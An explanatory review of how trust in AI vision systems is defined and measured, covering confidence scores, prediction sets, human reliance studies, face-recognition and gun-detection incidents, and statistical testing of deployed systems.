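Separately built models can make the same mistake, as can the members of an ensemble. *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering* (Ren and Chandra, 2026) introduces a set of test videos that contradict common expectations. On some of these, models from different families confidently gave the same wrong answer because they relied on what usually happens instead of what the video showed.

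Ren and Chandra therefore use agreement as one signal among several. They ask each of three models every question four times, with the usual frames, slightly shifted frames, more frames, and frames in reverse order. A small classifier then estimates from the 12 sets of option probabilities whether the original answer is right, without changing that answer.

In an early version of the method, the choice to use the new score depended on how similar the new videos were to the old ones, which could be checked without labels. This version failed on one collection, where the new score ranked a model's errors worse than the original confidence did. The final version needs labelled questions from the new collection and replaces the original confidence only if the new score ranks errors reliably better on them.

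The researchers tested this version on two collections, with 963 and 911 questions. When the system answered only half of the questions, the error rate was about 6.5 percentage points lower than with the original confidence scores, averaged over the three models. For one model on the second collection, the method kept the original scores because its check showed no reliable improvement. The gains require 12 model runs per question instead of one, and labels for half of the new videos, which may cost more than having a person review the doubtful answers.

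### Police body-camera footage

Police body-camera footage presents most of these difficulties. The camera shakes, several people act at once, and the most important events are rare. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from real recordings of encounters between police and civilians. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the test contains 185 hours of public footage from Illinois, California, Texas and Washington, DC. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

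The researchers tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL. On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77% of the time, and the worst were right 11% of the time. The researchers did not test the specialised products that police departments already use, so the results don't show how well those work.

As with the fall alarm, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare events such as a drawn weapon. A police department would need to know the model's recall and false-alarm rate for each action to judge whether it could help find such events.

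Mustafa and Husain tested newer models in November 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, on 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. Each system had to list the events in a recording with their start and end times, choosing from 16 types such as handcuffing and Taser use. An event counted as correct if its type matched a reference event and the time the two shared was at least 0.3 of the total time they covered. This rule is lenient, since a ten-second event reported five seconds late still passes with an overlap of 0.33.

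The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 63.1 out of 100. If precision and recall were equal, the system with this score would miss 37% of the reference events, and 37% of the events it reported would have the wrong type or time, or match no reference event.

The researchers' own system, which combines several models, did best on five of the six measures. Even so, the recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of the spoken lines to the wrong speaker. All the systems did worse on long recordings, noisy sound and footage from edited releases. The sample is small and consists mostly of serious incidents that reached the news, so results could differ for routine footage. Some models may also have been trained on these public recordings, which would inflate their results.

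The systems output a type and a time for each event but no confidence score, so a reviewer cannot start with the least certain events. The reviewer can use the times to go straight to the relevant footage and delete events that it does not support, but must watch the rest of the recording to find events that the systems missed.

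## What trust is and how it is measured

A reviewer who reads a system's list of events from a body camera and skips the rest of the recording is relying on the system. Reliance is what a person does with an output, such as following it, checking it or ignoring it. It does not show what the person thinks, because the reviewer may believe the list is complete or may have no time to watch two hours of video.

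### What the definitions require

In a widely used definition, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that this party will do a particular thing that matters. Taking the risk is a separate step. A guard who is willing to let the fall alarm watch a corridor alone trusts it, even on a night when he patrols the corridor anyway. Predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees will not trust that boss with bad news.

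*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, instead defines trust as an attitude, in a chain where beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour. The guard believes that the alarm is usually right, feels he can depend on it, plans to act on its alerts, and then does so. But he may trust the alarm and still not act on it, because he is too busy or trusts his own eyes more. On either definition, trust influences reliance but does not determine it.

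Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, write that people trust a system to do something specific, and call this a contract. A guard may trust a detector to find people by day but not at night. On this definition, there is no trust if the person sees no risk, however good the system is. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can fulfil that contract. Reviews such as *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) list reliability, robustness and transparency among the properties that make a system trustworthy.

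### A guard without a choice and an operator without trust

If the rules require a guard to walk to the camera after every alert, and a supervisor checks the log, then the guard following 100% of alerts is no evidence that he trusts the alarm. Mayer and colleagues point out that controls and a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. The guard also has little to lose by following alerts if nobody blames him for false alarms. A better test would be whether he skips his own patrol while the alarm is running, when he is free to choose and a missed fall would count against him.

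Suppose an operator checks every number plate by hand although the software reads 99% of them correctly. The software is trustworthy for the contract "read plates correctly", but the operator does not trust it. This lack of trust can undermine the benefits of automation. Lee and See mention paper mills where this happened because operators rejected automated controllers.

The operator may still have a good reason. If most of the errors fall on foreign plates and her job is to handle them, the 99% does not apply to her work. Jacovi and Miller call distrust warranted when it is caused by the system's inability to keep the contract in question. They also distinguish distrust from an absence of trust, since someone who has never seen the system has no belief about it either way. Lee and See use the word more narrowly, for trust that falls short of what the system can do, so in their sense an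 operator who rightly refuses to depend on a bad system does not distrust it.

Trust can also be unwarranted when the system is good. If the operator trusts the software because its screens look polished, she would trust it just as much if it misread half the plates. Jacovi and Miller therefore propose measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. People need to see enough results between the two measurements to notice that the system has changed, because otherwise even warranted trust may stay the same.

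### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when reliance rises and falls with the system's reliability in each case. In Lee and See's further breakdown, trust has good resolution if large differences in the system's capability lead to large differences in trust. It is specific if it varies between the system's functions and from one moment to the next.

Average accuracy cannot secure this, because it is the same number for every case. Suppose a system reads 1,000 plates. It is right on 95% of the 800 it reads by day and on 55% of the 200 it reads at night, or 87% overall. Two operators each accept 800 readings and check the other 200 by hand:

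| | Readings accepted | Wrong readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts four in five, regardless of the time | 800 | 104 |
| Accepts all by day, checks all at night | 800 | 40 |

Two users can rely on a system equally often, while only one of them relies on it where it is reliable. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Even a model that is right on only half of all yes-or-no questions would be useful to someone who knew which half. They mention calibrated probabilities as one way to reveal such patterns, although the probabilities help only if they also differ between easy and hard cases.

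### Asking people

The most common questionnaire for trust in automation is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers measure trust. People rate how far they agree with positive and negative statements about a system. Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so a single score can combine all the answers.

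In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested this in a preregistered online experiment with 1,485 participants, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. As a 2008 analysis had suggested, the answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single scale.

Whether trust and distrust share one scale or have separate scales affects what a score means. Suppose one guard has no opinion of a new camera system and gives 4 out of 7 for both trust and distrust. Another finds it accurate but suspects that his employer uses it to watch the staff, and gives 6 for both. A single scale reverses the distrust rating (6 becomes 2) and takes the average, so both guards score 4, whereas separate scales preserve the difference between them. However, positive and negative statements can also form separate groups because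 some people respond differently to negative wording, so finding two groups does not prove that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

A more basic objection applies to any questionnaire that people fill in with nothing at stake. Jacovi and Miller argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They sorted seven collections of language tasks by how much effort each task takes a person and whether a mistake would do harm, and only two or three were suitable for studying trust. People who watch someone else use a system risk nothing themselves, so their ratings may show how trustworthy the system seems but not whether they would depend on it.

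Questionnaires can also predict behaviour badly. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%.

### Watching what people do

Behavioural studies often ask people for an answer, show them the system's answer and record whether they switch. The overall switching rate says little until researchers split it by whether the system was right. Suppose two people each disagree with a system on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the system is right on 60 of them:

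| | Switches when the system is right | Switches when it is wrong | All switches | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Second person | 57 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 75 | 79 |

Both switch 75 times, but the first would have done slightly better by always accepting the system's answer. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* describes a study that sorted behaviour this way into appropriate trust, overtrust (following a wrong answer) and undertrust (rejecting a right one).

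These names imply that trust caused the behaviour. The guard who follows every alert under orders would count as overtrusting whenever an alert was false. Lee and See list other influences on reliance, including workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system, so "overreliance" and "underreliance" would be more accurate names.

Judging each decision by its outcome can also penalise good judgement. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time and a person has no other information, accepting them all is the best policy, but one in ten of those decisions will still count as overtrust. It is fairer to compare a person's results over many cases with the best results possible from the information they had.

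### Measuring bodily signals

Researchers also use eye movements, skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity as signs of trust. They can record these signals continuously without interrupting someone with questions, so they could track changes in trust from moment to moment. For example, an operator who keeps looking from an alert to the live picture may be checking the alert because she doubts it.

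The main objection is that none of these signals is specific to trust. Skin conductance and heart rate change with stress, effort and surprise, whatever their cause. The operator may look at the live picture because the rules require it, or because something interesting is happening in it. To interpret the signal, researchers have to compare it with a questionnaire or with behaviour, so the weaknesses of that measure also affect the interpretation.

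### Subjective logic

Some researchers compute a "trust" score for the model itself, without observing any users. Many of these scores use subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence. It represents what is known about a statement, such as "this camera's alerts are right", by three numbers that add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, they are

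belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The 2 is a conventional weight that keeps some uncertainty however much evidence there is. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability to assume without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability is

expected value = belief + base rate × uncertainty.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
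|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The last two rows have the same 80% success rate, but ten times as much evidence lowers the uncertainty from 0.17 to 0.02 and moves the expected value closer to 0.80. Each row corresponds to a Beta distribution over the true success rate. The standard deviation of this distribution is 0.12 after 10 trials and 0.04 after 100. The evidential networks described earlier use the same arithmetic, but they estimate the amounts of evidence instead of counting successes.

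Subjective logic also has rules for combining opinions. One rule, averaging fusion, is for two sources that observed the same process, and it amounts to averaging their evidence. Combining the last two rows this way would give 44 successes and 11 failures, with a belief of 0.77 and an uncertainty of 0.04.

### DeepTrust

Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *There Is Hope After All*, apply these rules to a whole neural network. Their method, DeepTrust, works as follows:

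1. Someone supplies an opinion about the training data, such as full belief for clean images or full uncertainty for damaged ones.
2. DeepTrust passes these opinions through the network. Where the network multiplies an input by a weight, DeepTrust combines their opinions with a rule for "both are true". Where the network adds results together, DeepTrust fuses their opinions.
3. During training, each output close enough to the true label counts as a success and every other output as a failure. The resulting opinion is combined with the opinion about the labels.
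4. DeepTrust fuses the opinions from steps 2 and 3 for each output, and then fuses all the outputs. The expected value of the result is the network's trust score.

Cheng and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One had a single hidden layer of 1,000 units and the other had two layers of 500. The researchers randomly altered the labels of some training images and marked those images as fully uncertain.

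| Images with altered labels | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, two layers | Trust score, one layer | Trust score, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 36.1% | 37.2% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Cheng and colleagues suggest using the trust score to choose between networks of similar accuracy. Here the single-layer network had the higher score, but it made about as many mistakes as the other network, so the results do not show that it was the safer choice. Its score also stayed at 0.50 while its accuracy halved.

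A second demonstration is even weaker. DeepTrust gave a trust score of 0.21 to a network's prediction that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US presidential election. However, the researchers used the election results to calculate the score, so no one could have used it as a warning beforehand.

The method also depends on the opinion supplied in step 1. Cheng told Tech Briefs that DeepTrust assumes the noise in the data is known in advance and does not detect it. An engineer who does not know how good the data are can declare them fully uncertain.

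### NetTrustScore

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, need only a model's answers and confidence scores on labelled test images. They reason that people lose trust in someone who is confidently wrong, and also in someone who is hesitantly right. Each answer with confidence *c* therefore gets

*c* if it is right, and 1 − *c* if it is wrong.

NetTrustScore averages these values within each class and then across classes. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 scored 0.776 and the smaller MobileNet-V2 scored 0.739. ResNet-50 was right more often (75.6% against 68.7%), but its average confidence when wrong was also higher (0.565 against 0.493).

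NetTrustScore is not a proper loss, because it can reward the overconfidence it is meant to penalise. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group of images. If it gives them all a confidence of 0.8, matching its accuracy, its average score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it gives them all a confidence of 1, the average rises to 0.80. Wong and colleagues suggest penalising confident mistakes more heavily in uses such as medicine, by raising 1 − *c* to a higher power. Squaring it lowers the first average to 0.65 but leaves the second at 0.80.

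### Whether model scores measure trust

None of these calculations includes a person with something to lose, so they would give the same result for a network that nobody used. By Jacovi and Miller's definitions, accuracy and similar measures can provide evidence that a model is trustworthy, but they do not measure trust. For example, doctors could ignore a network their hospital had installed even if it had a score of 0.95.

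Defenders can accept this point about the word and still argue that the scores contain information that accuracy lacks. In *PaTAS*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) present a newer method based on subjective logic. They criticise DeepTrust for mixing rules meant for different kinds of opinion. Their own score describes how far a prediction rests on reliable inputs and on parameters learned from reliable data, and they state that it is not a probability of being correct.

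In one experiment with PaTAS, researchers replaced the labels in a collection of breast tumour measurements and trained a network on the result. The network matched the labels on 96–98% of the corrupted training data but only 3–4% of correctly labelled test data. An engineer who had only the corrupted data would have thought the model excellent, but PaTAS gave it a trust score of 0.

The researchers had given PaTAS the information that the labels were bad, so the experiment shows that the score reflects known label problems, not that PaTAS can detect them. The score also depends on a setting for how large a correction to a parameter during training must be to count as evidence against it. With clean data and a test accuracy of 97%, the score was 0.88 at one setting and 0.62 at another.

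In further tests, Ouattara and colleagues estimated the opinions about the inputs by checking how well each image matched the training images. They found that this check accounted for the method's ability to detect unfamiliar and corrupted images. Passing the opinions through the network added information about how the model had been trained, which checking the inputs alone cannot provide.

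## How people act on reported uncertainty

A trust score has an effect only if someone reads it and makes a different decision. In experiments, people who see a system's uncertainty usually change how often they follow the system, but their final answers often don't become more accurate. Any improvement can be judged against how well the person would do alone or how well the system would do alone, and the second standard is often harder to beat.

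### A confidence score against none

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared people who saw an AI's suggestions and confidence scores with people who saw only the suggestions. Those who saw the scores followed fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones, and their performance did not improve. The researchers suggest that seeing the scores reminded people that the AI could be wrong. Such a reminder makes people more cautious in general, which helps only if they can tell which suggestions to doubt.

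*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with images. Londoners judged whether two photographs showed the same man, first alone and then with a face-recognition system's answer. Of the 160 pairs, 144 matched. One group of 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counted as a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system was right on every pair, and participants knew it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

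The two groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, and both improved by about the same amount with the system's help. Nobody got every pair right, although anyone who copied the system's answers would have. People who saw only the yes-or-no answer were more inclined to say "same person", and so to make the mistake that at a border means accepting somebody else's passport. The system's answer also changed their confidence about as much on doubtful pairs as on clear ones, whereas people who saw the score changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold.

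The groups took part in separate, consecutive experiments, so something other than the display could have caused part of the difference. The system made no errors, so the study cannot show whether a score helps people catch them.

### Scores that are too high

People rarely notice when confidence scores are miscalibrated. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people with an overconfident AI adopted its answers 69.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for people with a well-calibrated one. They also followed wrong advice more often (41.3% compared with 28.2%). Only 26% of them recognised that the scores were too high, and 29% of people with an underconfident AI recognised that its scores were too low.

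Users therefore can't be expected to learn from experience to correct a vendor's inflated scores, at least not within a short experiment. Calibration reduced the harm but did not remove it. Some of the remaining 28.2% is unavoidable, because even advice worth following is sometimes wrong.

### Prediction sets against a single label

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from sets of suggested labels whose size varies with the model's uncertainty. In the image task, people saw a household object from an odd angle for 0.22 seconds and chose one of 20 labels. Fifty people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, which had 1.68 labels on average. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that each contained the correct label in roughly 94% of cases.

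People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three fixed labels, by about half a standard deviation. The same was true in two text tasks. In the image task, people with three labels were not significantly more accurate than people with no help. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label, a sign that the model was sure. There was no consistent effect on speed.

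This experiment did not compare sets with a single label. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did, with 600 people and 1,000 possible labels. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, 12 of them heavily damaged by blur, snow or frost. One group had no help. The others saw the top label with its softmax score, the top ten labels with their scores, or a prediction set without scores. These are the results for the damaged photographs:

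| Photographs | Model's top label is right | No help | Top label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 100% | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, sets of about 30 labels | 0% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, sets of about 91 labels | 10% | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy photographs, a single label worked best because it was always right, while people shown a prediction set still had to find the right label in it. On hard photographs, people shown a single wrong label did worse than people given no help. Prediction sets avoided this problem, but sets with 91 labels were no better than no help.

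An operator can't choose the best display for each row, because the researchers sorted photographs into easy and hard using the true labels, which an operator doesn't have. Across all photographs, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with sets, so the choice of display mattered much less than having one. The sets also contained the true label for 90% of the hard damaged photographs, although the conformal guarantee does not cover such images.

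A smaller experiment, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), found no significant difference in accuracy between people shown prediction sets and people shown single labels, but those shown sets reported more trust in the model. With only 15 people per group, according to Zhang and colleagues, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy.

Prediction sets may also help some groups more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, asked 200 people to name the occupation of someone in a photograph shown for one second. Prediction sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% when the person photographed looked young, but by only 8% when they looked older. Calibrating each age group separately, which equalises coverage, widened the gap. The odds then rose by 37% for photographs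 of young-looking people and fell by 9% for photographs of older-looking people.

This is because the model was worse at classifying older people, so their sets had to be larger to reach the same coverage, and larger sets help people less. The figures for older people are too uncertain to prove harm, but separate calibration also widened the gap between groups in a text task and an audio task. Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes across groups instead, although this gives up equal coverage.

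Another design makes people choose their answer from the prediction set. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, note that this can raise average accuracy but harms anyone who would have answered correctly alone and finds the right answer missing from the set. Their method limits how often this harm occurs but gives up some accuracy.

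*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best use of a prediction set is not fully defined, so even an ideal user would not know exactly what to do with one. A nurse who sees {falling, sitting down} cannot tell whether the probability of a fall is 60% or 5%, and needs that number to decide whether to go and look.

### Reviewing face matches

A person often has the final say over a face-recognition match, on the assumption that they will catch the system's mistakes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested this with 129 members of the public. Each saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

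The system's help raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's accuracy alone. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, its advice made people less accurate. They lost 31% of their initially correct answers after ten seconds of viewing and about 45% after two or five seconds. The published counts also imply that when the system was right and the person was wrong, the person switched only about half the time.

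People were more likely to switch to the system's answer when they doubted their own. Those who had been guessing switched on 30% of the pairs the system got right and 33% of those it got wrong, while those who had been certain switched on 6.7% of both. They had little else to base the decision on, because the photographs had disappeared and the system gave no score. A reviewer who can study both photographs might do better.

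Results from other experiments vary:

| Experiment | Person alone | System alone | Person with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, matching faces | 65.3% | 92.3% | 78.9% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, a difficult question task | 37.0% | about 76% | 49.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, labelling photographs with the top label | 41% | 57.5% | 63% |

The second row comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where adding explanations to the AI's answers raised people's confidence but left their accuracy at 48.8%. The 57.5% in the third row is calculated from the mix of photographs each person saw. In that experiment, people using the system did better than people alone or the system alone. The same was true in Cresswell and colleagues' household-object task, but in their two text tasks the model alone did better than people who had its help.

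In these experiments, people and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone mainly when the system was much more accurate than the people. Results also varied between people, which the averages don't show. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* identified a skilled subgroup who, with the system's help, matched faces better than either they or the system could alone.

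### Why the combination falls short

One proposed mechanism is anchoring, in which seeing an answer shifts a person's own judgement towards it. A shift alone doesn't prove anchoring, because it is sensible to move towards the answer of a system that is right 92% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from an early experiment, described by Hua and colleagues, in which on-screen labels influenced people who had been told to ignore them. The effect may also be larger when the task is harder. Mueller and colleagues report that *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found a larger bias when the faces wore masks.

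If people answer before seeing the system's answer, it can't influence their first judgment, but they may then stick to that judgment. This could explain why Hua's participants rejected so much good advice. An alternative is to collect both answers independently and combine them statistically. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which this outperformed both the person and the algorithm alone.

People also become less vigilant when errors are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. In Mueller's yes-or-no group, the bias towards "same person" was already strong in the first 40 pairs. This suggests that people quickly learned which answer was usually right, and that tiredness is probably not the whole explanation. A more accurate system could make its reviewers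 even less vigilant, because they would see fewer errors.

Uncertainty can also disappear when people pass results on. Similarity scores of 0.52 and 0.98 are both reported as "match", and the next person may hear only "we have identified him". Each recipient then relies on a threshold that somebody else chose for a different purpose, such as deciding which pictures a guard should check.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

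The alert at a Baltimore County school in October 2025 shows how this can happen even after a successful review. The county's schools use Omnilert software to search camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the procedure. Trained safety staff check every alert, then either validate it and notify the police or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

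On the evening of 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating crisps. The school system gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
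| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Allen said police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. They found only the crisp packet.

Accounts differ on what caused the model's false alarm. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. Allen, who saw the image, told the Banner that it looked like a bag of crisps. The Banner later reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education had concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered the alert. The inspector general found no racial bias, because the software detects objects and does not take race into account. Allen's grandfather disputes this finding. Software that ignores race can still raise more false alarms for one group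 than another.

Omnilert and the school system said the technology had worked as intended, which is true in the narrow sense that it flags possible guns for people to check. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

The reviewers corrected the model's error within two minutes, so the armed response resulted from what people did afterwards. The principal opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the video on a phone and overlooked the cancellation. According to the inspector general, the principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them from the police department, but the officers who went to the school were responding to a report of an armed person. A better-calibrated score would not have helped, because the reviewers had already caught the error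 and the principal missed their correction.

The police said their officers had responded appropriately and proportionally to the information they had. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year. The inspector general's report also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

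### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI's face-recognition software, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. West Fargo's police chief said the search returned a "potential suspect with similar features" to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, and that his department passed this on to Fargo.

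The model wrongly suggested Lipps, but its output was only a lead. A Fargo detective then wrote in court documents that she appeared to match the suspect's face, body type and hairstyle. This was weak confirmation, because the software had already selected her for resembling the suspect, and people often misjudge unfamiliar faces. Nobody from the department contacted her before her arrest in July 2025. She spent more than five months in jail, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. The case was dismissed on Christmas Eve after her lawyer produced bank records of purchases in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

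Lipps's lawyers say police used face recognition as a shortcut and did not investigate whether she had been in North Dakota. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, admitted errors and said he would not have allowed the use of West Fargo's software. His successor pointed out that prosecutors and a judge had found probable cause for the warrant, according to Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*. Fargo now requires a unit commander to approve each search and allows only state or federal bodies to run it, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). These rules control who approves and runs searches, but checking where Lipps had been would have provided evidence that did not depend on her face.

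## Testing a system before and during use

Fargo's new rules specify who may approve and run a face search. A police force also needs to know how often the software is wrong on the pictures it will receive. It can seldom learn this from a vendor's accuracy figure, which comes from tests on pictures of other people taken with other cameras.

### Stating the conditions

Testing starts with a written statement of the conditions the system is meant for, which developers of self-driving cars call the operational design domain. For the fall alarm, it might look like this:

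| Condition | Meant for | Not meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 3 to 5 metres | Ceiling cameras looking straight down |
| Light | Daylight and lit streets | Unlit areas |
| Weather | Dry or light rain | Fog, snow, water on the lens |
| Crowding | Up to ten people in view | Dense crowds |
| Events | A standing adult falls | Someone slides out of a wheelchair |

The last column tells the operator when to send a guard on patrol instead.

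Testers then measure errors within each condition, and in combinations such as rain at night. An overall average depends on the mix of test clips. If the alarm catches 98% of falls by day and 70% at night, its overall recall is 95% in a test with nine daytime falls for every night-time one, and 84% in a test with equal numbers.

### How many trials are enough

If a system errs at a rate *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate when no errors occur. For 3,000 trials, this limit is about 0.1%. It rises to 0.16% with one error and 0.26% with three.

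Dividing the trials among conditions makes the result for each condition less certain. If each of ten conditions has 300 error-free trials, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% for each. Only clips that contain a fall count as trials for measuring missed falls. If 3,000 ordinary clips include six falls and the alarm catches all six, it could still miss up to 39% of falls. Testers therefore stage falls, although a healthy actor may fall differently from a frail patient.

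### Why frames are not trials

Suppose the 3,000 trials are really 3,000 frames from 12 clips of 250 frames each. Frames from one clip tend to be right or wrong together. For clips of *m* frames, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

effective trials = frames / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same clip. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth 24 trials. If every clip is entirely right or entirely wrong, they are worth 12, and the upper limit after an error-free test is 22% instead of 0.1%.

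The simplest remedy is to count each clip as one trial. If clips from the same camera share errors, each site counts as one trial instead. Suppose testers check 1,000 frames at each of four sites and find error rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 7%. The average is 3%. Treating the frames as independent gives a standard error of 0.27 percentage points, but calculating it from the spread between sites gives 1.35, five times as much. Checking more frames at the same sites would barely reduce the larger standard error, so testers would need to add sites.

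### Testing the parts and the whole chain

Testing a detector or face matcher on its own allows many inexpensive trials and helps locate faults, but it can give a misleading picture of the installed system. Police in Essex used live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the software found 89% of listed people in a laboratory evaluation with an existing dataset. In an experiment with paid actors, the police system identified 50.7% at the same threshold. The cause of the gap is not clear from these two figures, but a buyer who saw only the laboratory result would have expected far fewer misses.

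Essex Police had also cited a threshold of 0.6 from a test of another company's software. Different algorithms use different scales, so that figure doesn't show the right setting for Essex's system.

The whole chain includes any step that joins tracks across cameras, and the people who act on the result. In the Baltimore County case, the reviewers cancelled the gun alert and the failure came afterwards, so a test that ended with their decision would have counted the alert as a success.

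A test report also needs to include the answer rate and calibration, as well as accuracy. The answer rate matters because a system can make fewer errors simply by leaving more cases to staff. Calibration matters because operators choose thresholds by score, and they cannot predict how the system will perform at one threshold from its accuracy at another.

### A test of police face matching

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. Police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. A search compares a picture of an unknown person with these photographs and lists the ones whose similarity score passes a threshold.

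The country's measurement institute tested the algorithm, made by Cognitec, and published the results in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was false. The table gives the share of searches that returned the right person, and the share of the second kind that returned a false match:

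| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
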